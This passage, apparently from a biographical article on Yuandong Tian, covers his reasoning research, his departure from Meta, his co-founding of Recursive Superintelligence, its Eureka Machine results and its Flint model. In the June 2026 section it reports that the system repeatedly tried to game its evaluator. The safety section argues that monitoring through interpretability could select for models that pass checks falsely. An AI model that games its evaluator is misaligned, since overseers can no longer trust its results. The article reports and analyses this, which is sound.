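Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer (the standard type of language model) with only two layers can do this. The first layer records the two ends of each link. The second finds the links that start at any point in the current blend and adds their endpoints. A final filter removes noise and evens out the weights. The model needs about D thoughts, where D is the largest number of steps between any two connected points. The best known result for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n points.

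That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many steps. The paper leaves open whether a better method might need far fewer. The construction also needs longer vectors as the vocabulary grows, because every token has its own direction.

The experiments suggest that models can learn something like it. A two-layer model trained with Coconut solved nearly all of a set of ProsQA problems that took three or four steps. Models using written reasoning solved about 75 per cent with two layers and 83 per cent with twelve, where guessing would get 50. The Coconut model's thoughts resembled the vectors of reachable points much more than unreachable ones, although its training had shown it only a single correct path. In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), the same six authors gave a partial explanation. During training, a simplified model follows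 particular links with only limited strength, so it never settles fully on one route.

Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on models of up to 4 billion parameters, far larger than the original GPT-2 but still small for a language model.

### Other papers and standing at Meta

*GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with Tian and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech as joint advisers, cut the memory that a training algorithm needs for its own records by up to 65.5 per cent by compressing the gradients. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), Tian, again working alone, divided grokking, a network's sudden shift from memorising to generalising, into three stages. First the output layer memorises the data, then the hidden units each learn useful features, and finally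 those units interact to fill in whatever is missing.

He also worked on alignment training, which aims to make language models behave as people intend. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as last of five authors on Kevin Yang's *RLCD* (2024), a paper on aligning language models through reinforcement learning. He co-wrote *Sail into the Headwind* (2025), with Paria Rashidinejad as first author, about preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training without doing what the scores were supposed to measure.

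It is unclear when Meta promoted Tian to Research Scientist Director, but his publications suggest that in that role he mostly advised others on practical work and did some of the theory himself. Of the 14 conference papers dblp lists for 2024, he was last author of six and first author of one. He was sole author of papers at major conferences in 2023, 2025 and 2026, all about how networks learn.

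The self-supervised learning paper received an Honorable Mention for the Outstanding Paper Award at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Xinlei Chen's staff profile at Meta AI also lists an ICML honorable mention that year. In 2022, Tian and eleven co-authors won a Distinguished Paper Award from CGO, a conference on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Their paper was on CompilerGym, a set of tools for AI research on making compiled programs run better. By his own account, Tian has also been an area chair, overseeing the review of a group of submissions, at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, CVPR and AISTATS, all leading conferences in AI, machine learning or computer vision.

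## Why did he leave Meta, and what has he done since?

By Tian's account, his team moved from FAIR in January 2025 to help Meta GenAI, the division that built Meta's Llama language models, with Llama 4. He says on his homepage that he co-led its reasoning work, which trains a model to work through hard problems in steps before answering. Meta laid him off nine months after the move.

### Llama 4 and the layoff

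Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and many developers found them disappointing. Maverick first ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. But Meta had entered an unreleased version tuned for conversation, and the version that the public could download ranked outside the top 30. Meta also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. Neither Scout nor Maverick was a reasoning model, so their reception is little evidence of the quality of Tian's own work.

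That summer Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved the company's AI groups, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge. A small group inside the division, TBD Lab, took over the newest language models.

On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. Wang explained in a memo to staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would have more scope and impact, Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that the cuts affected FAIR and the teams for AI products and infrastructure. TBD Lab had no cuts and kept hiring. Tian and several members of his team were among those laid off.

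Tian gave a different explanation. After the cuts, he said that the people responsible for the problems were not the ones Meta had dismissed. In November he told Silicon Valley 101, a Chinese video channel, that groups inside Meta had come into conflict over scarce computing power as language models became the priority. The Star's *Meta Platforms' AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* reported the interview in English.

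Both explanations could be true. In his memo, Wang explained why Meta wanted a smaller division, but not why FAIR had to shrink while TBD Lab grew. Competition for chips would help explain that, since a company short of computing power usually favours the group building its main product. Tian's claim about blame is harder to assess, though the layoffs weren't simply a punishment for Llama 4, since Meta also cut product and infrastructure staff. Press reports confirm the number of jobs cut, the teams affected and Wang's reasoning, but Tian is the only source for the January move, the conflicts over computing power and the claim that blame was misplaced.

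### Joining Recursive

Tian had nearly chosen his next job by the time of that November interview, though he couldn't say so yet. He explained the decision when he spoke to the channel again in June 2026, and Huxiu published the text as *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义？* (2026). So many people had contacted him in the weeks after the layoff that he could not answer them all. Other start-ups mostly wanted a head of AI or a head of research, while Recursive Superintelligence, which was just forming, offered to make him a co-founder. He already knew two or three of the other co-founders, including Tim Rocktäschel, a former Meta colleague and earlier co-author.

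He gave two more general reasons. As a novelist, he wanted to try a different life. He also thought that AI teams were becoming smaller and faster, with less friction, and he had seen the problems of large teams himself. This is close to the argument in the memo that announced his layoff.

Recursive has eight founders:

| Founder | Background |
|---|---|
| Richard Socher, chief executive | Former chief scientist of Salesforce, founder of the search company You.com |
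| Yuandong Tian | FAIR |
| Tim Rocktäschel | Google DeepMind and University College London |
| Jeff Clune | Google DeepMind and the University of British Columbia |
| Alexey Dosovitskiy | First author of the Vision Transformer, an influential image-recognition network |
| Josh Tobin | OpenAI |
| Caiming Xiong | Salesforce's AI research group |
| Tim Shi | OpenAI, then co-founder of the business software company Cresta |

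Rocktäschel and Clune are known for work on open-endedness, the attempt to build systems that keep making discoveries instead of stopping at a fixed goal. Tian told Silicon Valley 101 that he and Xiong work on modelling and post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. He also helps build the software that lets AI agents carry out long tasks.

When Recursive launched in May 2026, it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), the company then had fewer than 30 employees and no product. Tian said investors had backed the people. He said a plan in AI can be out of date after two months, so a team's ability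 to react quickly matters more.

The plan is to automate AI research first and other sciences later. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". (The Next Web wrote "50,000 doctors", probably meaning PhDs.) Tian said AI would first take over tedious, repetitive research work, which people can't do around the clock because they have to eat and sleep. It would then start finding new ideas itself.

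### The results of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Recursive published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system, the Eureka Machine, starts from a goal that a computer can score, such as training a small model in less time. It proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next one. It follows many lines of research at once and can reuse a discovery from one task in another.

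Recursive tried it on three public benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news site, gives the figures:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Error of a small language model after five minutes of training on one GPU (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds needed to train a small model to a set standard on eight GPUs | 79.7 | 77.5 |
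| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 small GPU programs, where 0.5 is an ordinary version and 1 is the limit of the hardware | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoChat error is measured in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed, beyond the model's predictions, to reproduce each byte of a text. The previous best came from a project with dozens of people and hundreds of AI agents. Recursive's recipe trains a model of the same quality about 1.3 times as fast.

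Its most important discovery there was a lightweight kind of short-term memory. As the model reads each token, it looks up stored vectors for the last two tokens and for the last three, and mixes them into the information that attention passes on. After "New York", for example, the model would not have to work out from scratch that the two words belong together. The lookup tables are small, so different phrases sometimes share an entry. Each layer assigns phrases to entries differently, so two phrases that share an entry in one layer probably won't in the next. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had published a related idea, but 机器之心 describes this version as new to the public literature.

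The improvement on NanoGPT Speedrun came from several small changes. In one, the system used less precise 8-bit numbers for some attention calculations, which doubled their speed, but kept 16-bit numbers where errors would have made training unstable. In another, it added random noise to the weight adjustments and gradually reduced it to zero, so that training explored widely at first and settled later.

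The result on the third benchmark is harder to dismiss as a product of the founders' own expertise. Few engineers can write very fast GPU programs, and the team said that it had no specialists in GPU programming and that the ideas came from the system. The system's score closed 18 per cent of the remaining gap to the hardware limit. Nvidia, which created the benchmark, is an investor in Recursive.

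In July Recursive agreed to run the system on Amazon's cloud service under a multi-year contract worth $410 million. In Amazon's announcement (2026), Socher said that the system could "outperform years of human optimization". This is generous, because people made almost all of the improvement in NanoGPT training time. Over about two years, they had cut it from around 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds. Recursive's system started from their best code and removed another 2.2 seconds, beating their latest record, which was difficult to improve after so much work.

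The results also fall some way short of self-improvement. The system made other models train faster, but nobody showed that this made it a better researcher. In a conference talk with the same title as the company's report, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) also distinguished short optimisation runs like NanoChat from systems that improve themselves.

The system also had a safety problem. According to Loop Daily (2026), a digest of AI news, Recursive admitted that the system kept trying to game its evaluator, the program that scores the experiments. Tian had studied this behavior, called reward hacking, at Meta. Four days before the report came out, Huxiu had published his view that humans could still judge such systems reliably, because AI did not yet match human standards of evaluation. That may be right, but people at Recursive had to keep strengthening the automatic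 evaluator as part of the research loop.

### Flint

On 14 October 2026, Huxiu wrote in *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* that no company had yet made the self-improvement loop work and that even Recursive had produced no verifiable research results.

The point about the loop was fair, but the second charge was too harsh. Recursive had put code from the June work on GitHub, and all three benchmarks were public.

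A week later, on 21 October, the company released its first model, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months. The Eureka Machine worked on nearly every part, including the training data, the training methods and the software that runs the finished model.

Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. It has 256 experts and picks six at a time, plus one that is always active. The Eureka Machine began with a design of 35 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), of which 3 billion were active for each token. After testing alternatives, it settled on 40 billion in total and 2.5 billion active. The larger total lets the model store more of what it learns, and the smaller active part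 makes it faster.

The next problem was memory, because 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 80 gigabytes, more than most laptops have. The system compressed most of the model to 4 bits per parameter, including the output layer, which engineers normally leave alone. Compressing that layer matters for speed because, with so little of Flint active at once, it makes up a large share of what the computer reads for each token. To recover the lost accuracy, the compressed model then trained on its own earlier answers, with the 16-bit version as its teacher. Recursive says the result scores within 0.7 points of the original. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reported that Socher put the reduction in size at 71 per cent. That would leave about 23 gigabytes.

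The company says Flint produces more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro and beats every other mixture-of-experts model under 50 billion parameters on tests of coding agents. It scored 89.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro v2, a set of software engineering tasks, according to *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026). The same article wrongly calls Tian the original author of YOLO, a program for detecting objects in images. Recursive warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger commercial models, and advises users to break complex jobs into smaller ones.

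Anyone can now download the model and test these figures, so the October criticism no longer applies to Flint's performance. It still applies to how Flint was developed, because outsiders can't tell from the finished model how much the Eureka Machine contributed or how long the human team would have needed without it. Nvidia reported that the Eureka Machine's code made Flint 55 per cent faster on Nvidia's RTX Spark computers. This supports one of the claims, though Nvidia is an investor and sells those computers.

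Recursive also has not yet closed the loop, which would require Flint or a later model to make the Eureka Machine better at research, and that machine to then build a better model. Recursive calls Flint a starting point. A record in late November was credited to the "Eureka Machine". The name suggests a link to Recursive, but it is unclear what produced the record. It is also unclear which parts of any of this work are Tian's own.

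### Tian on scaling

In the November 2025 interview, Tian questioned the scaling laws, the observed pattern that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. In a common form,

L = L₀ + aC^(−b),

where L is the model's error, C is the computing power used in training, and L₀ is the error that no amount of training can remove. The numbers a and b come from experiments. Because b is small, each improvement costs far more than the one before. If b is 0.05, for example, halving the removable part of the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

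His interviewer later recalled his view as "LLMs are a pessimistic future". He was still sceptical in a June 2026 interview. According to Huxiu's summary, he thought that computing power alone could not sustain progress and that companies would compete increasingly on model design. But he did not reject language models, and he thought that Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that wants to rely on reinforcement learning alone, without language models, would be held back by the lack of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

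METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of this acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. These estimates contradict any forecast of a slowdown, but they are compatible with Tian's narrower claim that computing power alone would not be enough. They also support his decision to bet on automated research.

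### How far has self-improvement come?

According to Huxiu's summary, Tian also rated the technology at level 1 or 2 out of 10 in June 2026. He thought each further level would be useful in itself, so he did not regard the project as all or nothing.

The ten levels have no published definition, and it is unclear whether he was rating Recursive's system or the whole field. The low rating still looked reasonable in December for a full loop that runs without people, because Flint needed a human team and people chose its goals. It looks too low as a measure of how much AI already contributed to research. Anthropic had said its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted by May, and the METR estimate suggests that such help was speeding up progress considerably. However, the evidence for that estimate is limited. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the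 evidence METR considered most useful.

Tian expected the effects on jobs to come sooner. According to Huxiu, he said in June that AI could already do most of the work of mid-level and senior engineers (levels 4 and 5) at large technology companies, and that layoffs would accelerate over the next three to five years. He compared people who move between big companies to fish jumping between drying pools.

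### Interpretability and safety

Tian's main answer to questions about safety is interpretability, the study of what a neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Before joining Recursive, he argued that researchers need interpretability whether or not scaling works, either to make sure that a superintelligent system will not do harm or to find out why scaling failed. In June 2026 he said that self-improving AI made interpretability more important than ever.

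He argues that people who understand a model's internal workings can judge what threats it might pose. When the interviewer asked how Recursive would tell an unexpected discovery from a loss of control, he replied that people could examine what the system had found and inspect the model's internals, then decide.

He also sees interpretability as a way to save time and money. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs, and researchers often have to wait until it ends to find out whether the model is any good. If they could tell from the model's internals halfway through, they could stop bad runs early. In his theoretical papers, including the one on grokking, he pursues the same kind of understanding on a much smaller scale.

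These two uses could conflict. If an automated research system keeps only the training runs whose internals look promising, over many rounds it will select some models that pass that check for the wrong reasons. The same measurement then becomes a less reliable test of safety. Keeping some checks out of the system's reach would reduce the problem. Tian's work on continuous latent reasoning creates another difficulty, because a model that reasons in vectors leaves no written steps for people to read.

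By December 2026 Recursive had not publicly demonstrated either use of interpretability. In June it responded to reward hacking by strengthening the evaluator, which checks a system's results from outside. It judged Flint by benchmark scores and speed. Tian's case for interpretability is plausible, but so far it describes what he hopes the company will be able to do.

He has no known public position on AI regulation or on slowing AI development, though the subject was prominent in his field. Shortly before the June results, Anthropic called for the industry to have the option of pausing frontier AI development if recursive self-improvement arrived.
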